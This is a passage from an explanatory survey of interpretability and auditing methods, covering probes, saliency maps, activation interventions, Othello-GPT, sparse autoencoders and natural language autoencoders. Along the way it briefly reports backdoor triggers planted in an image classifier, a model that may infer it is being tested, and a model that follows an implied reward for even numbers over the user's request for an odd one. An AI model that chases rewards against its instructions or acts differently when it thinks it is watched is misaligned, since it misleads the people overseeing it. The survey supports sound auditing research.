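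The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step, appended every possible next action in turn, valid or not, and recorded the activations and the probability the model gave the action's tokens. They used these records to test the same knowledge in two ways. They checked whether a linear probe could tell valid actions from invalid ones, and whether the model gave every valid action a higher average log probability per token than every invalid one.

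The probes were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of actions labelled valid that were valid) and recall (the share of valid actions that were labelled valid). Often, over 90% of the possible actions were invalid, so a probe that labelled every action invalid could be over 90% accurate but would have an F1 of zero.

| Plans used for fine-tuning | Best probe F1 | Valid actions all ranked first, Blocksworld | Valid actions all ranked first, Logistics |
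|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | about 1.0 | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without repeated states | about 1.0 | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal plans | about 1.0 | 9% | 4% |

The output probabilities of the model trained on optimal plans barely distinguished valid actions from invalid ones, but the probe separated them almost perfectly. These results are compatible because a model that has seen only optimal plans learns which action comes next in a good plan, and a valid but pointless action is about as unlikely there as an impossible one. Training on random walks, by contrast, rewards a model for giving some probability to any valid action. An auditor who relied on output probabilities would have underestimated what the model trained on optimal plans encoded.

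The probe also doesn't show that the model checks its actions for validity. Emami and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the plans changed, and they say it is unclear whether the model uses this information in planning. They report no probe on random labels or on the model before fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much of the encoding came from fine-tuning.

The model could also, in principle, have memorised the valid actions for each state separately. Three to five blocks can form only 1,013 different states, counting those in which the arm is holding a block, and the original random-walk data contained the same number of different goals. The probe scores are evidence against memorisation, because they stayed high on problems with six to ten blocks, which the model had never seen in fine-tuning. The planners themselves did much worse on those problems, and the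 one trained on ordinary random walks never reached the goal.

### One set of activations, many descriptions

A probe can pass every control and still not show which categories the model itself uses. Suppose a model follows three cards through a series of swaps, and its activations have a separate direction for each of the six possible orders. A linear probe can read the order. By adding up the right directions, it can also read which card is on top, or whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. In fact, it could perfectly read any of the 31 ways to divide the six orders into two groups. An auditor who tested only for the top card would find it and might report that the model tracks the top card.

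*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) addressed this problem by probing the same activations for both the full state and its parity, then copying activations between runs to see which ones affected the answer. Latitude and country pose the same problem, because a probe could compute an approximate latitude from country features alone.

One response is to require more than decodability. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses the term "linear world model" only for activations in which most of the variance lines up with the proposed description. If the true state is a point on a flat grid, the activations should form something close to a flat sheet. A strongly curved surface would fail this test, even though a linear probe may be able to read the grid coordinates from it. The test is useful for comparing descriptions, but it measures how prominent a feature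 is in the activations. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network would fail it despite the network's reliance on that feature.

The kind of probe can matter as much as the property it tests for. Researchers disagree about whether multilingual models process other languages through English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared probes that test which language's words can be decoded from an activation with probes that test which language's typical activations it resembles. The two kinds of probe gave different results for the same activations.

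A probe also does not identify the direction that the model uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read many task variables from a network that solves Sudoku and mazes, but deleting the probes' directions affected the network about as much as deleting random directions.

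A well-controlled positive result supports the claim that, for inputs like the ones tested, the activations at that layer contain the property in a form that a simple function can read, and that neither memorisation nor the raw input accounts for the score. The restriction to similar inputs can be serious. Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, in *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, found that models stored a lot of information about numbers, such as what they are divisible by, but the representations tended to hold only locally and were not robust.

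### When a probe finds nothing

A negative result is even weaker evidence about what a model knows, because it may come from the probe, the layer, the token position or the labels. Suppose a model has one direction for X and another for Y, and we want to probe for whether exactly one of them is true. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. A nonlinear probe can get all four, but only by doing the last step of the computation itself, and it could do the same for many properties that the model never computes. A more powerful probe is therefore less likely to miss information the model has, but more likely to detect a property that the model doesn't compute.

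The planner study probably contains a false negative. In Blocksworld, probes detected perfectly whether the arm was empty but did badly at detecting which block was on top of which. Yet the model's activations separated valid actions from invalid ones almost without error, and unstacking one block from another is valid only if the first is on the second. The activations therefore presumably contained some information about that pair of blocks. Emami and colleagues suggest that unbalanced labels may have hurt the probes' accuracy, since most pairs of blocks are not stacked at any given moment.

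*Before the Choice* (2026) looked for signs that Gemma represents alternative paths before choosing one, and its main test failed. Other probes on the same model read its eventual choice with about 97–100% accuracy, so the activations were not generally unreadable. The study therefore reports that its measurement procedure failed, and does not conclude that the model doesn't represent the alternatives. The test seemed to fail because the probe identified each path's label using a representation taken out of context. Replacing this with a representation taken from where the model reads the label improved the measurement. But the new representations might already contain enough information about the paths for the probe to reconstruct the answer by itself, so the improved probe needs its own control.

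## Which of the things it represents does a model use?

To find out whether a model uses a feature that a probe has found, researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes, or at least estimate whether it would. The earliest methods looked at changes to the input, and later ones change the model's activations.

### Maps of the input

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affects a particular output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares these maps to behaviourism in psychology, because both relate inputs to outputs and mostly ignore what happens in between.

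Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes one of the simplest methods, which covers one patch of an image at a time with a grey square and records how far the score for a class falls. In one example, a classifier's score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. This takes hundreds of runs for a single image, so researchers developed faster methods based on gradients. If S(x) is the score for a class, the simplest gradient map is

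E(x) = ∂S/∂x

This gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. The rate can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose there is only one input, *x*, and the score is the smaller of *x* and 1. When *x* is 2, the gradient is zero, although setting *x* to zero would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, probably the most widespread gradient method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline x₀, such as a black image, to the actual input:

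IG(x) = (x − x₀) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x dα

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the full score. With many pixels, the values add up to the difference between the score for the input and the score for the baseline. But if the baseline is black, every black pixel gets a value of zero, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

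Transformers seem to come with a saliency map already built in. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier position and adds up what it reads there:

output at position *i* = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*, and vⱼ is the vector of information the head takes from position *j*. A large weight on a position doesn't mean the position matters. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a position whose vector adds 0.1 to the score, and 0.1 on one whose vector adds 5, the first contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5. Later layers may also not use the information the head takes. And after the first few layers, the activation at a word's position contains information from other words, so a head that attends to that position may be using information from those words instead.

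### Two tests of saliency maps

A saliency map that explains a model's decision should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

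Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer, though people sometimes remember the result as a failure of all gradient maps. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its values stopped matching those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird, because the method multiplies by the input and so the bird's shape appears in the map whatever the network computes.

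In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks could only memorise the labels, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

Researchers have since used the random-weights test to check new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, ran it on its own maps and found that they changed substantially. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it highlights the right things.

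To test that, researchers need to know in advance what a model's answers depend on. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) arranged this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting triggers in an image classifier. For one trigger, they pasted a smiley emoji into a small fraction of the training images and labelled those images "bullfrog". After training, adding the emoji to a new image made the classifier answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They then tested 16 saliency methods on images containing such triggers and measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's location. Most did little or no better than an edge detector.

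The measure may be a little harsh, since a map could draw someone's attention to the emoji without covering it exactly. But the images already contained the trigger, an advantage that an auditor usually lacks.

Saliency maps are still a quick way to generate hypotheses about a single input. If a map highlights the background of a photograph, an auditor can replace the background and see whether the answer changes. The maps are less useful for the features that matter most in auditing a chat assistant. For example, a model might infer that it is being tested from a whole conversation, in which case no single word would carry that information.

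### Changing the activations

To test an internal feature, researchers run the model up to some layer, replace the activation *h* with an altered one *h′*, and let the model finish. If the output changes, something about the alteration affected it. Researchers commonly choose *h′* in one of three ways.

Ablation removes something. To remove a direction *u* of length one, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

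h′ = h − (h·u)u

They can also set individual neurons to zero or to their average values, and the choice can matter a lot. If a neuron's value is always close to 5, setting it to zero may disrupt the model even though the value doesn't distinguish between inputs. Setting it to 5 would be harmless.

Steering adds something. Researchers choose a direction *v*, often taken from a probe, and a strength α:

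h′ = h + αv

A related edit exchanges one concept's direction for another's, as Anthropic's researchers have done with words that Claude was disposed to say.

Patching copies an activation from a run on a second input. Suppose one prompt states that a key is in the red box and another that it is in the blue box. A researcher runs the model on the "blue" prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the "red" run. Let *y* be the score for "red" minus the score for "blue". The share of the difference that the patch restores is

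(y_patched − y_blue) / (y_red − y_blue)

If *y* is 4 in the red run, −2 in the blue run and 2.5 in the blue run after patching, the patch restores 4.5 of the 6-point difference, or 75%. Huang and Chang used this method on their shape-counting model. But a patch copies everything that differs between the two runs at that location. If the red box is also heavier, the 75% might reflect weight.

### What an intervention can miss

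A model may have more than one way to get the same answer. Suppose two neurons are both active when a drawer is latched, and if either is active, the model predicts that the drawer won't open. Removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so an auditor who tested them separately would conclude that the model used neither. Testing pairs would reveal the backup in this case, but even 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs, and a model might have more than one backup. Later layers can also partly undo the effect of an edit, which researchers call self-repair.

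An edit can also change the output for reasons unrelated to what the edited direction represents. If steering pushes an activation far outside its normal range, it may disrupt the model. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, had this problem with a model trained on chess games. To keep the model's moves valid, they had to reduce the strength of their edits exponentially as the game got longer. Patching is safer in one way, because the model did produce the copied activation, but the model might never produce that activation together with the rest of the second run.

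A badly chosen edit can also produce a negative result. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a longer study of the chess model, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar compared edits made with linear probes to edits made with sparse autoencoders. The probe edits succeeded 88% of the time and the autoencoder edits 41%. Someone who had tried only the autoencoder might have concluded that the model used its representation of the board much less.

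Interventions therefore need controls as much as probes do. A useful one is to make an edit of the same size in a random direction. Another is to check that the original edit changes the output in the specific way the claim predicts.

### Attribution graphs

Testing features one by one doesn't show how they combine. An attribution graph is meant to trace the whole route from an input to an output. Its nodes are internal features, and its edges are the influences of those features on one another.

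Researchers first train a replacement for parts of the model, in which a large dictionary of features reproduces what those parts compute. They run it on one prompt and hold the attention weights fixed at the values they took in that run. With those fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

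Suppose a feature for "the drawer won't open" receives a total input of 6. A "latched" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, and a "pull" feature with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 contributes 2. The remaining 1 comes from an error term, which covers whatever the dictionary didn't capture. Researchers then drop the weakest edges so that a person can read the graph. Kim and colleagues traced the "freight car" label back to graffiti in a similar way.

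Such a graph suggests a mechanism for one prompt. It doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, because the method holds attention fixed. It also omits inactive features that would have taken over if the active ones had failed, so it can miss backups, as ablation can. And it describes the replacement model, which may compute the same answer differently from the original. Researchers therefore have to test the important edges by intervening on the original model. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that replacements for modern language models are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the true features are. This is one reason researchers have spent years studying a much smaller model that plays a board game.

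### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. They also wanted to know whether the model kept track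 of the board or relied on a long list of correlations between moves.

Linear probes for black, white and empty squares got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls being unimpressed, because if the activations held only a compressed list of moves, a powerful enough probe could recover the list and work out the board itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes got about 25% of squares wrong, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, since training might have made the list of moves easier to read.

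Editing the activations gave better evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the model's activations until the probe indicated a different disc on one square, then checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. They counted every legal move the model missed and every illegal one it included. The model averaged 2.68 such errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain if the model was just looking up familiar sequences of moves.

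Later layers undid some of the edits. In one example, the researchers changed a disc at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. They got their best results by repeating the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

They also used these edits to make a saliency map of the board. They altered the model's record of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of a chosen move fell. For the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For a version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about good play. A saliency map of the input would have scored past moves instead, and the reader would have had to work out how those moves had changed the board.

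### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", compared with about 75% for "black", "white" or "empty". A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so colour depends on an either-or combination of owner and turn that a linear probe can't compute.

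This also made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer.

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, boards reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear probe, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear direction, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
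| Linear direction, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Linear direction, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The main objection to the nonlinear probes was that they might be computing the board from a list of moves. A linear probe is too simple to do that, so the objection doesn't apply to the linear result. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed, and Mitchell came to accept that the model uses its record of the board.

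The model probably has several ways to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often identified them in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. This was true even when Nanda and colleagues required only the squares that made each move legal to be readable. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may find them with a cruder method. Editing its record of the board still changed its predictions, but that doesn't show that using the record is the model's only way to find legal moves, or even its usual one.

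Later work has confirmed the basic finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on the game and concluded that they all learned something similar. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappeared instead of changing colour. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in this variant nearly as well as directions from a probe trained on the variant itself, although the two sets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found the exact direction the model uses.

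The directions may not be the most basic description, either. A full set of linear probes needs 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced these with a set of vectors for squares, a set for states and a rule for combining them. This reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters, and the original linear probes could be recovered from it. Edits based on either description left almost no errors. Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths on each test position, which may have made both descriptions look more effective than they are, but the experiment gives no causal reason to prefer either one.

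### A bag of heuristics?

None of this explains how the model works out the board. A person would update it after every move, using the same rule each time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't process a whole game by making one update per layer.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found many narrow rules in individual neurons. One rule, roughly, marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the other player if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 has a different owner from the one it assumes. In those cases, the model took longer to reach the right board, but later layers usually corrected the mistake.

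Lin and colleagues found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. Exactly 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal somewhere on the board. They counted only neurons in three middle layers that responded to patterns for a single move, and matched 75.2% of the patterns to a neuron that detected them almost perfectly. Switching off one such neuron in layers 3–6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, though other moves barely changed. They called their work an interim report and could not rule out that the model had also learned a compact algorithm.

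Singh and colleagues later automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. To test the descriptions, they switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Excluding the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the switched-off pattern and 0.76% of positions with a different one. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in more than 90% of positions with the switched-off pattern, the move kept at least 1% of its probability, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

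Some of those parts may look quite different. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes attention layers that copy each disc's colour from earlier moves. It also tested a specific theory of how neurons compute which discs to flip. The theory failed, which the paper treats as mild evidence against the account based on single-neuron rules. By contrast, Zhang (2026), a thesis on a transformer trained in a similarly controlled setting, extracted many readable rules from sparse features and confirmed through interventions that the features drove the transformer's predictions.

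The edits and the local rules are mostly evidence about different questions, though people often present the local rules as evidence against a world model. The edits show that the model encodes the state of the board and uses it to choose moves. The neurons show that it probably computes much of that state, and much of what follows from it, piece by piece. A model could do both. For legal moves, the distinction may even be partly one of presentation, because a model that recognised all 1,036 patterns would apply the rule perfectly on an 8×8 board, though it couldn't apply it to a larger one.

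Mitchell similarly argues that nobody has shown the model's picture of the board to be abstract or efficient, as a person's might be. But there is some evidence of abstraction. Chawla and colleagues trained a model on Othello in both ordinary and scrambled notation, then gave it an ordinary game and applied one fixed rotation to its activations at a single layer. At every layer except the last, this produced nearly perfect predictions in the scrambled notation. The model had evidently learned one board for both notations. This doesn't show whether it would use that board in a new task, which researchers have studied with fine-tuning.

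Whether a model uses a general rule or many local ones matters most in unusual positions, where a local rule may be missing or wrong. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises over the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. A detector without labels, based on how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% with the best sparse autoencoder. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether pushing the activations towards one of the three violations would make the model play an illegal move.

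## Can an auditor list salient features without knowing what to look for?

Researchers knew that Othello-GPT had a board to track, but their linear probes worked only with the right labels. An auditor of a chat assistant knows much less about what to look for. A probe can detect only the property its labels describe, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a fixed list of concepts may miss those the model has learned on its own.

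Researchers have tried to find salient features without knowing what to look for by splitting activations into many parts and labelling the parts afterwards, and by training language models to describe activations in words.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers call the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary latents. For an activation *h*, the autoencoder computes a value *fᵢ* for each latent, which is zero for most of them, and adds up the latents' directions *dᵢ* in those proportions:

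ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

In the simplest version, the values can't be negative, the directions all have length one, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values. If *k* is 32 and there are 64 times as many latents as dimensions, an activation of 4,000 numbers is represented by 32 of 256,000 latents.

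Researchers don't have to decide in advance what the latents should stand for, and many turn out to match recognisable concepts. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) emphasises that nothing in the objective rewards this. Someone therefore has to label the latents afterwards. Researchers usually collect the passages on which a latent is most active and ask a language model what they have in common, which might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". To score the label, they give it to another model, which predicts where the latent will be active.

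Such labels are often poor. Feldhus and Kopf report that when researchers first tried this on the individual neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels reached a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual activity. Even a label with a high score can be wrong. A latent labelled "legal clauses" might respond to the word "shall" in long sentences, and the label would predict its activity well until the auditor looked at a different kind of text.

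### Gaps in the dictionary

A dictionary can also leave features out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But the larger dictionaries' latents often broke up into combinations of simpler ones, so a larger dictionary isn't simply a better list. For example, a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

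Rare features are especially hard to capture. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites a finding that a dictionary may need billions of latents to capture rare concepts reliably. This is a problem for auditors, who often care about behaviour that is rare in ordinary text.

The sparsity penalty can also create gaps. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction *s* and the word "snake" along a perpendicular direction *w*, so that its activation on "snake" is *s* + *w*. If an autoencoder has one latent for each direction, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ). If it uses a single latent pointing halfway between them, the penalty is only √2, or about 1.41, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours a "snake" latent that includes the "starts with S" direction, and the separate "starts with S" latent does not activate on that word. *SAEBench*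 (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, calls this feature absorption and describes how a "starts with S" latent might be active on 95% of the right tokens but miss an arbitrary 5%, which an auditor who trusted the label would not know.

Combining latents doesn't always recover what is missing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a linear classifier trained on the original image representations reached an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of latents. The comparison favors the classifier, which had different supervision and was scored on its own training data, but the gap is large.

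### Dictionaries for untrained networks

The random-weights test for saliency maps can also be applied to dictionaries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and had a language model label 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score a label, they showed a model passages with certain tokens highlighted and asked whether the highlighting fitted the label.

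In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and measures of reconstruction were often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring was therefore picking up something meaningful, but something that doesn't depend on training.

The latents in the random networks were probably picking up the words themselves. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activity. A latent that responds only to "serendipitous" is easy to label accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained networks, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, a difference the usual scores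 don't measure.

However, random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones among the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained transformers than in random ones. So the latents of a trained model can reflect what it learned, but a good average score doesn't show that they do. Another baseline keeps the trained model and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes using five latents from such an autoencoder did only 3–8% worse than probes using five from a fully trained one.

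### Must everything a model computes be a feature?

A complete dictionary would fully describe a model only if everything the model computes took the form of features that can be understood individually, which is a strong assumption. For example, a model might count how many times it has repeated some step. The count would affect the output but correspond to nothing in the text, so the passages on which it was active might have nothing visible in common.

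A system can also act on knowledge that no single feature represents. When a chess program prefers one move after searching thousands of continuations, it stores that preference internally, but the reason for it is spread across the whole search. Othello-GPT is a milder case. Its many local rules together largely substitute for the rules of Othello, though no single direction represents those rules.

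Adding more latents may even make the description worse. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. Six latents describe this exactly, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with nine latents could instead learn one for each combination, such as "red circle", so that only one would be active at a time. This description would be sparser, but it would hide the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately.

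An auditor can use a dictionary to find worrying features, but if nobody finds a latent for a feature, the model may still have it.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that uses ordinary English in place of a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA as two language models trained together. The activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation into a short text, called an explanation. The activation reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

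Both models are adapted copies of the target, the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The activation, scaled by a constant, replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, usually about two-thirds of the way through. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

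Training minimises the average squared error,

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where *h* is an activation scaled to length one and *z* is an explanation sampled from the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

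An unmodified copy of the target responds with nonsense when given a late-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never processed such an input. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain. The verbalizer is then trained to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

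Reinforcement learning then improves on the guesses. The verbalizer writes explanations, and those with smaller reconstruction error get a higher reward, so training makes them more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was after the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The method also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

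### Changing an explanation to change the output

The reconstructor allows a causal test that is simple to set up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it", and ran the NLA on the line break that followed. The explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions,

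Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

gave them a direction for steering the model:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

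The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction might just have made that word more likely in general. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions also indicated a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a direction that made odd answers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond in the same way. The experiment shows that the edited direction affects the choice, which makes the direction useful to an auditor whether or not the state behind it is a belief.

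### How often are the explanations false?

NLA explanations contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' claims about the input against the text and found three rough guides to reliability.

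Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about other details. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are also more often true. Deleting a true claim tends to increase the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

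These guides come from claims that someone can check. Nobody knows whether the same error rates apply to claims about what the model is thinking, which are the claims auditors most want.

Smaller models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that, for each one, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported by the source text. Not all of these claims were false, since the text neither confirmed nor ruled out some of them. The explanations were still informative, because a model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

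Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. In Anthropic's Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B.

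### What good reconstruction shows

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Lisbon" whenever the activation encodes Madrid. The reconstructor can learn the substitution, and the reconstruction error will be as low as if the text were true.

Zhang and Turner came close to building such a system. They asked Claude to make its warm-start summaries false, then trained the NLA as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This is partly because the false summaries still usually quoted the final word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the passage about that word. An NLA trained on that passage alone reached 0.67. But the warm start doesn't control everything. When they had Claude end every summary by demanding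 the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the demand within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without improving the reconstruction.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 claims to false alternatives, one at a time, to measure how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference. The test missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation, so 2% is a lower bound. Still, the reconstruction worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist.

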